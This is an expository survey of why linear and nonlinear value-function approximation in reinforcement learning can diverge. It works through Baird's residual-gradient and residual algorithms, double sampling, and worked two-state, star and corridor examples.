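# Early remedies for unstable value-function approximation, 1995 to 2009

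## Why approximate value functions diverge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Most of its standard algorithms use a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state the program may be in. On small problems, the program stores these estimates in a table with one entry per state, and by the early 1990s theorists had proved that several table-based algorithms converge. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the program computes its estimates from a formula with a limited number of adjustable weights. Around 1995, several researchers showed that replacing the table with such a formula can make the same algorithms diverge, so that the estimates grow without limit. This can happen even on a problem with two states and no rewards, where the formula could represent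 the correct values exactly. Remedies proposed from 1995 to 2009 improved stability, but each had drawbacks.

### Values, tables and the Bellman operator

The setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions available in each, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the condition that nothing earlier than the current state matters. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

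V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

With γ = 0.95, a reward that arrives fourteen steps later counts about half as much. Some algorithms instead estimate Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

The Bellman operator T turns one value function into another. It replaces each state's value by the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′:

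(TV)(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The true value function is the only one that T leaves unchanged. If the aim is to find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, T takes the largest of these expectations over the available actions, and its fixed point is the value function of an optimal policy.

Value iteration starts from any guess and applies T repeatedly. If two functions V and W differ by at most m at any state, then TV and TW differ by at most γm. This is because, for a given state and action, the expected reward is the same in both, so they differ only by γ times an average of the differences at the possible next states. Taking the best action preserves the bound, because the maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changed most. T is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference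 at any state. T leaves the true value function unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, less than one per cent of the initial error remains after ninety rounds.

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. TD(0), the simplest of the temporal-difference algorithms that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, needs only observed transitions. When the process moves from s to s′ with reward r, the program computes the temporal-difference (TD) error

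δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and changes the table entry for s by αδ, where α is a small step size. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, does the same for Q(s,a), with γ times the highest Q-value at s′ in the target. Both algorithms bootstrap: they move one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. With a table this is harmless. On average each update moves one entry part of the way to the value that T would give it, so the contraction argument carries over once the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule and the noise averages out. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, credit Watkins and Peter Dayan with the 1992 proof for Q-learning.

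When a program stores the value of each state in a table, updating one entry does not change the others. How often it updates each state therefore affects only the speed of learning, as long as it never stops updating any of them. When the program instead computes the values from shared weights, an update for one state can change the values of others, so the frequency of updates can also affect whether learning converges.

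### From tables to weights

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) formulates Tetris as a Markov decision process. A state consists of 200 squares, each empty or filled, and one of seven falling pieces, so a table with one value per state would need up to 7 × 2²⁰⁰ entries, about 10⁶¹. The paper instead describes each state by a few features, such as the height of the wall and the number of holes in it.

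The simplest approximate value function is linear. It writes the value as a weighted sum of features, V(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values for state s and θ is the list of weights. Fitting the weights by ordinary regression requires examples of the correct values, but as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy stress, nobody has samples of the optimal values before knowing how to act optimally. The program therefore has to compute its targets from its own estimates.

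TD(0) does this with the update

θ ← θ + αδφ(s)

TD(0) is a semi-gradient method because it follows only part of the gradient of the squared TD error. The target also depends on the weights, so the direction of steepest descent for δ²/2 is δ(φ(s) − γφ(s′)). TD(0) keeps the first term and drops the second, as if the target were constant. Leemon Baird called algorithms of this type direct.

Its average behaviour depends on a matrix and a vector. Write φ for the features of the current state and φ′ for those of the next, and let E stand for the average over the transitions from which the program learns. Then

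A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ],  b = E[rφ]

and the expected update is θ ← θ + α(b − Aθ). It stands still where Aθ = b. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, gives the same condition as E[δφ] = 0: the TD errors need not vanish state by state, but they must be uncorrelated with the features.

A second route to the same point passes through fitted value iteration, in which each round applies T to the current estimate and then fits new weights to the result by least squares. The fit is a weighted projection. Out of all functions that the features can express, it picks the one with the smallest squared distance from TV, counting each state in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. With C = E[φφᵀ], the matrix that appears in any least-squares problem, one round amounts to

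θ ← θ + C⁻¹(b − Aθ)

This is also stationary exactly where Aθ = b. The solution is the TD fixed point. Applying T to its value function and projecting the result back onto the representable functions gives the same value function. The mean squared projected Bellman error is the squared distance between a value function and the result of these two operations. It equals (b − Aθ)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ) and is zero at the TD fixed point. Without the projection, the difference is the Bellman residual, TV − V, which in general cannot be zero at every state unless the features can express the true value function.

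An iteration can have a fixed point and still diverge from it. Sutton and colleagues explain that the expected TD(0) update converges from every starting point, for a small enough step size α, only if all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. With a single weight, A is a number, so this condition means that A must be positive.

### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's counterexample has only two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to itself. There are no decisions and all rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximation multiplies a weight θ by a single feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The estimated values are therefore θ and 2θ, and both are exact when θ = 0.

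Let γ = 0.95, let both states count equally, and apply one round of fitted value iteration. Both states have state 2 as their successor, so both targets are 0.95 × 2θ = 1.9θ. The new weight w has to make w and 2w as close as possible to 1.9θ, which means minimising

(w − 1.9θ)² + (2w − 1.9θ)²

The minimum lies at w = 1.14θ. In general, each round multiplies the weight by 6γ/5, so the weight grows whenever γ exceeds 5/6. With a factor of 1.14, a weight that starts at θ = 1 reaches about 3.7 after ten rounds and about 700 after fifty.

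T is still a contraction. It reduced the largest value from 2θ to 1.9θ, a factor of 0.95. The fit then increased it. No single weight can give both states the value 1.9θ, so the least-squares projection assigns 1.14θ to state 1 and 2.28θ to state 2, which raises the largest value by a fifth. If size is measured by the root mean square instead, the increase comes from T, which raised it from 1.58θ to 1.9θ, while a least-squares fit never increases it. T shrinks distances measured by the largest difference, and the projection never increases distances measured by the root mean square, but neither measure provides a guarantee for both operations.

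TD(0) takes small steps instead of refitting, and fares no better. For this example

A = ½ × 1 × (1 − 1.9) + ½ × 2 × (2 − 1.9) = −0.45 + 0.10 = −0.35

while C = 2.5 and b = 0. (The factor 1.14 reappears as 1 − A/C.) The expected update multiplies θ by 1 + 0.35α. Any positive step size makes the weight grow, and a smaller one only postpones the growth. On a transition from state 1 the program finds the successor worth almost twice as much as the current state and raises θ. On a transition from state 2 to itself it finds a slight overestimate, because of the discount, and lowers θ a little. The raise is four and a half times the size of the cut.

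A process that follows these transitions would soon be stuck in state 2, so weighting the two states equally may look artificial. Sutton and colleagues make the equal weighting arise naturally by adding a second action. The program goes left or right from either state with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each, but it is estimating the value of always going right. This is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from states or actions in different proportions than that policy would produce. At their discount factor of 0.9, A is −0.2. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a two-state case with the same outcome and calls the correct weight, zero, a repelling equilibrium. It also calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data by its current name, the deadly triad.

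### Baird's star problem

Value estimates can diverge even when there are enough weights to set each state's value independently. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) shows this with the star problem, which has six states and seven weights. States 1 to 5 all lead to state 6, which leads to itself, and again every reward is zero. State i, for i from 1 to 5, has the estimated value w₀ + 2wᵢ, and state 6 has the value 2w₀ + w₆. All six states share w₀, and each of the other weights belongs to one state. The weights can therefore produce any six values, just as a table can.

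Suppose the program updates all six states equally often, starting with w₆ = 10 and every other weight at 1. The first five states then have a value of 3, and state 6 has a value of 12. With γ = 0.95, the target for every state is 11.4, so the TD error is 8.4 for each of the first five states and −0.6 for state 6. In one sweep, the updates to the first five states raise the shared weight w₀ by a total of 42α, while the update to state 6 lowers it by only 1.2α, even though w₀ counts double in that state's value. This double weighting also means that the net increase in w₀ raises the target, and the next sweep starts from a larger gap. State 6 does not keep its lead forever, because the private weights of the other states also grow, but the swings that follow get larger. Under the expected updates with small steps, the values diverge for every γ above 14/15, or about 0.933.

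In the star problem, a full least-squares refit would have been safe. The fit can set all six state values independently, so it reproduces TV exactly, and fitted value iteration becomes ordinary value iteration. The incremental semi-gradient update fails because it lets a correction to one state change the values of the others before they are updated. In the two-state example, both procedures fail. Baird also found the instability in other approximators, including sigmoidal neural networks and memory-based systems, and his counterexamples covered linear Q-learning as well as linear TD(0).

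### Divergence in experiments

Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such cases are rare in practice by running a procedure they called smooth value iteration on small control tasks. In this setting, values are costs to be minimised, each action has a certain outcome, and there is no discounting. They drew a sample of states in advance. In each round, for every sampled state, they added each action's cost to the estimated cost of the state it leads to and took the smallest sum. They then trained a function approximator on the results.

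They distinguished four kinds of outcome. In good convergence the approximator fits the estimates accurately in every round and arrives at the optimal function. In lucky convergence it fits the intermediate rounds badly and still ends with an optimal policy. Bad convergence means that the estimates settle, but on a poor function and a poor policy. Divergence means that small errors of fit grow from round to round and the estimates never settle. Their experiments produced all four, though the combinations they tabulated happen to include no case of bad convergence:

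| Task | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional gridworld | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Gridworld with puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car on a hill | not reported | not reported | good | diverged |

The gridworld is a unit square. The program must reach the upper right corner in steps of length 0.05, each with a cost of 0.5. The optimal cost is exactly linear, 20 − 10x − 10y, so both linear and quadratic functions can represent it perfectly. Yet linear regression on 256 random states took more than 500 rounds to reach an optimal policy, and quadratic regression diverged even though its error of fit was smaller throughout.

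The divergence starts with the intermediate value functions. After m rounds, exact value iteration has found the cost of the lowest-cost path of m steps, which is flat over most of the square and slopes down near the goal. A quadratic surface that is nearly flat in the middle and bends down towards the goal corner must also bend down at the opposite corner, where it underestimates the cost. When the program looks one step ahead from neighbouring points in the next round, a step away from the goal appears to lower the cost, and this error enters the new targets. The dip deepens with every round. Boyan and Moore describe the resulting policy as "anti-optimal" because it steers away from the goal. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost makes the problem worse because it favours underestimates, a bias that can lead to poor choices even when the estimates are stable.

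Polynomials spread a local error over the whole square, but Boyan and Moore found the same instability with a highly local method. Local weighted regression fits each point mainly to its stored neighbours and can represent the optimal value function of the puddle task almost perfectly, yet it still diverged. In total, four of the eight combinations of task and approximator diverged, even though the tasks were simple. Eight is a small sample, and the test was harsh because, without discounting, nothing shrinks the errors by a fixed factor between rounds. Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, replaced the one-step targets with the costs of simulated runs.

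### Why the policy's own states restore convergence

Any explanation of these failures also had to account for the successes. Gerald Tesauro had trained a world-class backgammon program in 1992 with temporal-difference learning and a neural network. Sutton suggested in 1995 that in every failure, the experimenter had chosen which states to update by a rule independent of the process, instead of following the process from state to state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy turned this suggestion into a theorem in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). They thank Sutton for pointing out that their own two-state counterexample disappears under on-line sampling.

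If the program follows the policy it is evaluating, then in the long run it spends a fixed share d(s) of its time in each state, and one more step of the process leaves these shares unchanged. We can measure the size of a function V by the weighted sum of squares Σ d(s)V(s)². Replacing V at every state by its average over the next states cannot increase this sum. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and the average of the squares over next states, weighted by d, is Σ d(s)V(s)² again, because the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. T multiplies the average over next states by γ, so it contracts distances by γ in this measure. The least-squares projection uses the same weights d, because the data supply them, and a projection never enlarges a function in its own measure. In the two-state example, T and the projection were safe in different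 measures. Here they are safe in the same one, so T followed by projection is a contraction, with the TD fixed point as its only fixed point.

It follows that A is positive definite, meaning that x·Ax is positive for every nonzero x, so the average TD(0) step has a component towards the fixed point from any starting point. The weights converge with probability one if the features are linearly independent and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that the error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1−γ) times the error of the best fit that the features allow, a factor of 20 at γ = 0.95. An improvement by a reader, V. Papavassiliou, recorded in a footnote, lowers that factor to about 3.2.

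Sutton and colleagues give a shorter proof that is also useful for diagnosis. Each state has a balance, equal to the share of updates the program makes there minus γ times the share of updates whose target refers to that state. If no state has a negative balance, A is positive definite. When the program follows its own policy, the two shares are equal and the balance is (1 − γ)d(s), which is positive. In the two-state example, state 2 gets half the updates but is used in the target for all of them, so its balance is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. In the star problem, state 6 gets a sixth of the updates and is again used in every target.

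Under its own dynamics, the two-state process ends up in state 2 permanently. There A = 2 × (2 − 1.9) = +0.2, so the weight shrinks to zero, as it should. The updates need not match those dynamics exactly. The weight shrinks as long as state 2 receives more than nine elevenths of the updates, about 82 per cent, because the decreases from state 2 then outweigh the increases from state 1. Sutton and colleagues explain the intuition by treating a transition into a highly valued state as a promise of reward. A program that stays on the policy must next leave that state and learn whether the reward came. Under off-policy training, the program can update many times on the transition into the state and seldom on the transitions out of it.

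Other sampling distributions have no such guarantee. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the short conference version of the work, report that for every distribution other than the process's own, TD(0) diverges for some process and some linear approximator. This result does not rule out convergence for particular classes of problems. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) keeps the standard algorithm but restricts the process to chains that, in the long run, move between any two states equally often in each direction.

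The positive result covers only a fixed policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open what happens when the policy changes along with the estimates, as it does in Q-learning and in Boyan and Moore's control tasks, so the theorem does not establish that on-line sampling would have kept the quadratic fit from diverging. The result also requires the approximation to be linear in its weights. In their 1997 paper, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a chain of three states with zero costs and a formula with one weight, whose value functions lie along an outward spiral. T shortens and rotates each function, and the nearest point of the spiral to the result lies further from the origin than the starting point did. The estimates then diverge even though the program follows the chain faithfully. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy considered the example contrived and did not know whether a neural network could behave in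 the same way.

### What a remedy can change

A program often cannot follow the policy it is evaluating. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy while the program explores with another, and the distribution of historical data depends on someone else's behaviour. In 2001, Doina Precup, Sutton and Sanjoy Dasgupta proposed reweighting the updates to match the evaluated policy's distribution. The correction is a product of probability ratios over the whole history, and according to Sutton and colleagues, its variance is so high that researchers abandoned the approach.

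If the data have to stay as they are, a designer can change the objective, the approximator, the targets or the solver. In the two-state example, the Bellman residual and the projected error are both smallest at θ = 0. The semi-gradient update moves away from that minimum, but true gradient descent on either error would not. The approximator matters because its fit turned two equal targets of 1.9θ into 1.14θ and 2.28θ, whereas a fit whose outputs are averages of its targets would stay within their range. The program can also compute its targets from complete sequences of observed or simulated rewards, which makes every target zero in this example, whatever the current weight. Finally, it can solve Aθ = b directly, which gives θ = 0 even when A is −0.35 and small update steps would move away from that solution.

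## Gradient descent on the Bellman residual

To prevent divergence, Baird proposed what he called a residual gradient algorithm. It follows the full gradient of an error that is zero only when V = TV, including the part of the gradient that the semi-gradient update drops. The algorithm converges under broad conditions, but it can be very slow, and if transitions are stochastic, it needs two sampled next states per update where TD(0) needs one.

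### The missing term

The mean squared Bellman error is

E(θ) = Σ d(s)[(TV)(s) − V(s)]²

where d(s) is the share of updates that state s receives. Suppose for now that each state has only one possible successor. The Bellman residual at s is then just the TD error δ. Write ∇V(s) for the list of derivatives of V(s) with respect to the weights, which for a linear approximator is the list of features. The gradient of δ² is 2δ[γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s)], so a step against it, with the factor 2 absorbed into the step size, gives the second of these updates:

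semi-gradient: θ ← θ + αδ∇V(s)

residual gradient: θ ← θ + αδ[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

The residual-gradient update differs from the TD update by the term γ∇V(s′). When a state's estimated value is lower than the reward plus the discounted value of its successor, both updates raise the state's value. The residual-gradient update also reduces the difference by lowering the successor's value.

In the two-state example, the transition from state 1 to state 2 has a TD error of 0.9θ and a bracket of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the weight changes by −0.81αθ. The transition from state 2 to itself has a TD error of −0.1θ and a bracket of 0.1, so the weight changes by −0.01αθ. On average the weight shrinks at a rate of 0.41α per update, whereas it grew at 0.35α under the semi-gradient update. Both transitions shrink the weight, so convergence no longer depends on how often the program updates each state.

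With the same numbers, the residual gradient learns more slowly when the semi-gradient update is safe. If the program follows the process and stays in state 2, TD(0) shrinks the weight at a rate of 0.2α, twenty times the residual gradient's rate of 0.01α.

### What the guarantee covers

With a linear approximator and a fixed policy, the mean squared Bellman error is a quadratic function of the weights with no local minimum other than the global one. Gradient descent reaches this minimum from any starting point if the step size α is small enough. In the two-state example, any α below 2/0.41, or about 4.9, works for the average update. The largest usable step size generally depends on the transitions. But for grid-based linear interpolation, which computes each value from those stored at nearby grid points, Schoknecht and Merke showed that a single constant step size works for every fixed set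 of transitions used repeatedly for updates.

With a nonlinear approximator such as a neural network, the error can have several local minima, and the method is guaranteed only to converge to one of them. This guarantee still holds under off-policy sampling. Harmon, Baird and Klopf, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, compared it with the guarantee for backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which also descends on an error and may not find the lowest point. The usual conditions for stochastic gradient descent apply: the value function must be differentiable in its weights, the weighting of states must stay fixed, the step sizes must shrink on a suitable schedule, and the sampled updates must equal the true gradient on average, which is the hardest condition to meet.

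A small residual also keeps the values bounded. The difference between V and the true value function V* is the sum of V − TV and TV − TV*, and in the maximum norm the second term is at most γ times the difference between V and V*. The largest error in V is therefore at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest residual. Descent with small steps never raises the mean squared residual, so the values cannot diverge on a finite set of states if the program keeps updating all of them. This holds even for Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's spiral. It does not establish how good the resulting minimum is compared with the TD fixed point.

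Harmon and colleagues used the method before Baird's 1995 paper, in a simulated deterministic game where a missile chases a plane and each controls its own acceleration. The missile tries to minimise a quadratic function of the distance and the two accelerations, while the plane tries to maximise it. Because the dynamics are linear, quadratic functions can represent the optimal solution, and the experimenters could calculate it for comparison.

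They tested direct and residual-gradient forms of both Q-learning and advantage updating. Advantage updating stores the value of each state and, separately, how much better or worse each action is than the one currently considered best. It divides this difference by the length of a time step. The division matters when steps are short, because a single action then hardly changes the return, so the Q-values of all actions in a state are close together.

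The direct form of advantage updating was too unstable to give meaningful results. In the long runs, the weights of direct Q-learning grew without bound, even after the experimenters cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. Residual-gradient advantage updating learned the correct policy weights to three significant digits, and its policy sometimes turned the plane towards the missile first so that it ended up further away. With residual-gradient Q-learning, the best learning rate over 40,000 updates was zero at the two shortest time steps, because any learning made the policy worse. Descending on the residual had kept the weights from growing without bound, but learning a good policy also required estimating advantages instead of Q-values.

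### Why the descent is slow

Baird used the hall problem, a corridor of states in which each leads to the next, to illustrate how gradient descent on the Bellman residual can slow learning. The correct value of every state is zero. Each state has its own weight, so the approximator is a table and the direct algorithm is stable.

Suppose the last state in the corridor already has its correct value of 0, while the state before it has a value of 5. The TD error for the transition between them is −5. The direct algorithm lowers the earlier value by 5α and leaves the last state's value unchanged. The residual-gradient algorithm lowers the earlier value by the same amount but also raises the last state's value by 0.95 × 5α = 4.75α, making a correct estimate wrong. The direct algorithm passes information only from later states to earlier ones, as the definition of value requires, while the residual-gradient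 algorithm also passes it the other way, almost as strongly when γ is close to 1. Errors therefore move back and forth along the corridor before they die out.

Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, explain the slowness by the condition number κ, the ratio of the error's steepest curvature to its shallowest. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly along the shallowest. They considered a corridor of n states with no discounting and a single reward of 1 at the end, so that every correct value is 1. In this corridor κ grows as n², and with the best constant step size, each sweep multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by (κ−1)/(κ+1).

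For ten states, κ is about 175, and the slowest part of the error takes about 400 sweeps to fall to one per cent of its initial size. For twenty states, κ is about 680, and the same reduction takes about 1,560 sweeps. With a step size of 1, each sweep of the direct algorithm is a round of value iteration, so it gets all the values exactly right in ten sweeps for ten states and twenty sweeps for twenty states.

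Function approximation slows learning further. Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2019) point out in *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* that a state and its successor often have similar features. ∇V(s) and γ∇V(s′) then nearly cancel. If the features are identical and γ = 0.95, the update is a twentieth of the semi-gradient step. Larger steps do not fix this in general, because updates on transitions between dissimilar states would then overshoot.

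Eight years after Baird's paper, Schoknecht and Merke (2003) proved in *TD(0) Converges Provably Faster than the Residual Gradient Algorithm* that, under certain conditions, the direct algorithm, TD(0), shrinks the error more per round in the long run. The proof applies when the values are in a table and the program updates synchronously, computing all the changes from the same old values before it applies any of them. It allows off-policy weightings of the states. Li (2008), in *A Worst-Case Comparison between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, objected that the conditions are quite restrictive. One of them is that a matrix describing the TD updates has only real eigenvalues, which is not true in general, and in practice programs usually update one transition at a time. The restriction to tables is the most awkward, because Baird proposed the residual gradient for other approximators.

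Schoknecht and Merke themselves showed that TD(0) and the residual gradient have no general ranking by speed with linear function approximation. In the two-state example, let p be the share of updates that go to state 2. TD(0) then shrinks the weight at a rate of (1.1p − 0.9)α, and the residual gradient shrinks it at (0.81 − 0.8p)α. TD(0) diverges when p is below 9/11. Between 9/11 and 0.9 both methods converge, and the residual gradient is faster at the same step size. Above 0.9 TD(0) is faster. Zhang and colleagues cite a less artificial case, an experiment by Schoknecht and Merke in which the residual gradient converged faster in a gridworld of four rooms with linear features. In most of the experiments they review, however, the residual gradient was slower.

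Schnell and colleagues explain why dropping half of the gradient can help by looking at the symmetry of the matrix that governs the iteration. This matrix is always symmetric for a true gradient method, but generally not for TD(0). For example, if the matrix has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then with small steps the error in the second direction shrinks a hundred times more slowly than in the first. Replacing the zeros with r and −r moves the two eigenvalues towards each other as r grows. At r = 0.495 both equal 0.505, which makes the slow direction about fifty times faster.

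They proved that, in any number of dimensions, adding such an antisymmetric part to a symmetric, positive definite matrix never reduces the smallest real part of any eigenvalue, and typically raises it. The gain can be largest where plain gradient descent is slowest. The corridor is an extreme case because all eigenvalues of its TD matrix are equal. The proof assumes that the symmetric part is positive definite, so it explains why TD(0) is fast when it converges but does not apply to the cases for which Baird needed a remedy.

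### Why chance requires two next states

So far each state has had one successor. If the next state depends on chance, the Bellman residual at s is the average TD error over the possible next states, and the objective squares this average. A program that observes one transition has a single sample of δ, and the average of the squared samples is something else:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

A small game shows how the mean squared TD error differs from the squared Bellman residual. The program moves from the start to a winning or losing state with equal probability and no reward. The game then ends with a reward of 10 from the winning state or −10 from the losing state. The correct values are 10 for the winning state, −10 for the losing state and 0 for the start. With these values and γ = 0.95, the TD error at the start is +9.5 half the time and −9.5 the other half. Its average is zero, so the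 Bellman residual is zero, as it should be for correct values. The average squared TD error, however, is 90.25, which is entirely variance.

Suppose the program uses the one next state it has observed to compute both δ and γ∇V(s′). It then performs gradient descent on E[δ²], which also penalizes the variance of δ. After a move to the winning state, it lowers that state's value by 0.95 × 9.5α, or about 9α, even though the value was correct. After a move to the losing state, it raises the losing state's value by the same amount. The rewards at the end of the game move both values back toward the correct ones, and the updates balance when the winning state has a value of 10/(1 + 0.95²), or about 5.26, and the losing state has −5.26. The program stores its values in a table that could represent the correct values exactly, and ordinary TD(0) would have found them, but this method settles on values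 little more than half as large.

Double sampling removes the bias. The program draws two next states, s′ and s″, independently from the same state and, where there is a choice, after the same action. It uses one for the error and the other for the gradient:

θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)][∇V(s) − γ∇V(s″)]

In the game, a transition from the start now changes the winning state's value only when s″ is the winning state. The error is computed from the other draw and is +9.5 or −9.5 with equal probability, so the changes to the correct values average to zero. Individual updates are still noisy, and the noise dies out only if the step size shrinks.

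A second next state is easy to obtain from a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but a robot or a trading program usually cannot go back and sample the transition again. Harmon and colleagues, who stated the requirement before the 1995 paper, suggested a system like Sutton's Dyna, in which the program learns a model of its environment and draws the extra state from that. The accuracy of the gradient then depends on that of the model. A program could also store the outcome of each transition and wait until the same state and action recur, but in a large or continuous space this may never happen.

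One sample is enough if the transitions are deterministic, as in the pursuit game. If they are only slightly random, the variance term is small, and so is the bias from using one sample twice. Gradient temporal-difference algorithms later avoided the second sample by using a second weight vector and a different objective. In 2025, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* still listed slow convergence and the need for double samples as the two drawbacks of Baird's approach.

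### Mixing the two updates

Of these two drawbacks, Baird tackled the speed with a wider class that he called residual algorithms. They take a weighted average of the direct update and the residual-gradient update. The weight φ is a number between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the features φ(s), for which the same letter is customary. With a single successor the mixed update is

θ ← θ + αδ[∇V(s) − φγ∇V(s′)]

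The mixture is the direct algorithm at φ = 0 and the residual gradient algorithm at φ = 1. The parameter sets how much weight each update gives to the gradient of the later state's value. The mixture still needs two samples of the next state if that state is random. Baird worked out direct, residual-gradient and residual forms of value iteration, Q-learning and advantage learning, a method related to advantage updating.

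How small can φ be without losing convergence? Let D be the average direct update over all transitions and G the average residual-gradient update. G points in the direction in which the mean squared Bellman error falls most steeply. Any other direction at less than a right angle to G also lowers the error, if the step is small enough. In terms of the dot product, this means

[(1 − φ)D + φG]·G > 0

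If D·G is positive, the direct update already reduces the error and φ can be zero. If D·G is negative, the condition becomes

φ > D·G / (D·G − G·G)

In the two-state example, D is 0.35αθ and G is −0.41αθ, so φ has to exceed about 0.46. At φ = 0.5 the weight shrinks at a rate of only 0.03α. The direct update only makes the weight grow, so φ = 1 is the best choice at a given small step size. Mixing can help only when there are several weights, because the direct update can then be wrong in some directions and faster in others. With several weights, the condition is also stricter than necessary, since the error may rise for a while before the weights reach the solution.

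The averages D and G change as the weights change, and a program that sees one transition at a time can only estimate them. Baird's adaptive rule keeps a running average of each kind of update, computes the smallest permissible φ from the two, and adds a small margin. The running averages lag behind the true ones, so adapting φ loses the strict guarantee unless something else keeps φ close enough to 1.

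Baird tested fixed values of φ on the star problem, where the direct algorithm diverges, and on the hall problem, where it does well. Each point on his curves averages 100 trials. In the star problem, learning was fastest with φ between 0.2 and 0.3 and slowed as φ fell towards about 0.1034, where the problem became unsolvable. A modest share of the residual gradient was therefore enough to stabilise the algorithm, and a larger share slowed learning. In the hall problem, the best value was φ = 0. The best setting thus differed between the two problems, and someone facing a new problem would not know in advance which one it resembles.

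Schnell and colleagues argue that this kind of interpolation does not work. If the curvature of the error is very small in some direction, even a slight admixture of the direct update can make it negative, and the iteration then diverges. This is a real danger in badly conditioned problems, but the general claim is too strong. For any given problem with a unique minimum, the smallest curvature is above zero, so some share of the direct update is always safe. In Baird's star problem, that share was close to nine tenths. However, the safe share may be tiny in exactly those problems where the residual gradient is slowest and speeding it up matters most.

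Their own proposal changes each weight in the direction of the residual-gradient update but by the size of the semi-gradient update. The dot product of this step with the residual-gradient update is never negative, so the step satisfies Baird's condition except when the product is zero, and there is no φ to tune. They support the method with experiments and a proof for two dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case, large neural networks, by adding a residual term to Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network chooses the action and another estimates Q. The algorithm normally relies on a target network, a delayed copy of the weights that supplies the targets and so slows the feedback from estimate to target. The residual term helped only when they also used the delayed copy to estimate the earlier state's value whenever they adjusted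 the value of the later one.

They chose the mixing parameter on a single task, making a simulated figure stand upright, and kept it at 0.05 for all 33 simulated control tasks. The area under the learning curve, which is larger when learning is faster, increased by a median of 20 per cent and a mean of 41 per cent. On the tuning task, a version without a target network worked best with the parameter at 0.4, where the residual term stabilised learning about as well as a target network did. Every version failed on this task at 0.8 and at 1, the latter being the pure residual gradient and the only setting with an unconditional guarantee.

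These tasks were almost deterministic, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to solve the double-sampling problem. On three Atari games, a residual version of the Deep Q-Network algorithm performed about as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards are the reason it did no better, since passing information forward in time may help less when there is seldom any reward to pass on.

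## Residual minimum or temporal-difference fixed point: which answer is better

The slowness of residual methods would matter less if they produced better value estimates. When the features can represent the true value function, both approaches have the same solution, because the true values bring both the Bellman residual and the projected error to zero. Usually the features cannot represent it, and the weights that minimise the mean squared Bellman error then differ from those at the TD fixed point. Either set of weights can give estimates closer to the true values.

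The two answers differ in the two-state example if the step from state 1 to state 2 now earns a reward of 1, which makes the true values 1 and 0. The best fit is θ = 0.2. At the TD fixed point, Aθ = b gives θ = 0.5/(−0.35), or about −1.43. The Bellman residuals are 1 + 0.9θ in state 1 and −0.1θ in state 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest at about θ = −1.10. Both answers have the wrong sign. At the residual minimum, the value of state 1 is −1.10 and the reward plus the discounted value of its successor is −1.09, so the estimates are almost consistent with each other even though they are far from the true values.

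The residual minimum has 3.4 times the root-mean-square error of the best fit, and the TD fixed point has 4.2 times. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, added rewards to the example in this way and found the residual minimum closer to the truth for every choice of rewards and discount factor. The TD fixed point grows without bound near γ = 5/6, where A passes through zero.

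### The A, B, C example

*Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives a contrasting example that favors the TD fixed point. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. From B the episode ends with a reward of 1, and from C it ends with a reward of 0. Episodes are short, so γ can be 1. The correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the TD fixed point matches them exactly.

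Gradient descent on the squared TD error with one sampled next state gives wrong values here, as it did in the game of winning and losing states. The value b of state B enters two TD errors, b − 1/2 on arrival and 1 − b on departure, and the sum of their squares is smallest at b = 3/4. By the same reasoning, C ends up at 1/4. With the correct values, the first transition has an error of 1/2 and the second has none, so the squared errors of an episode add up to 1/4. With 3/4 and 1/4, both transitions have an error of 1/4, and the total is only 1/8. The total is smaller with the wrong values because they spread the unavoidable error over two transitions.

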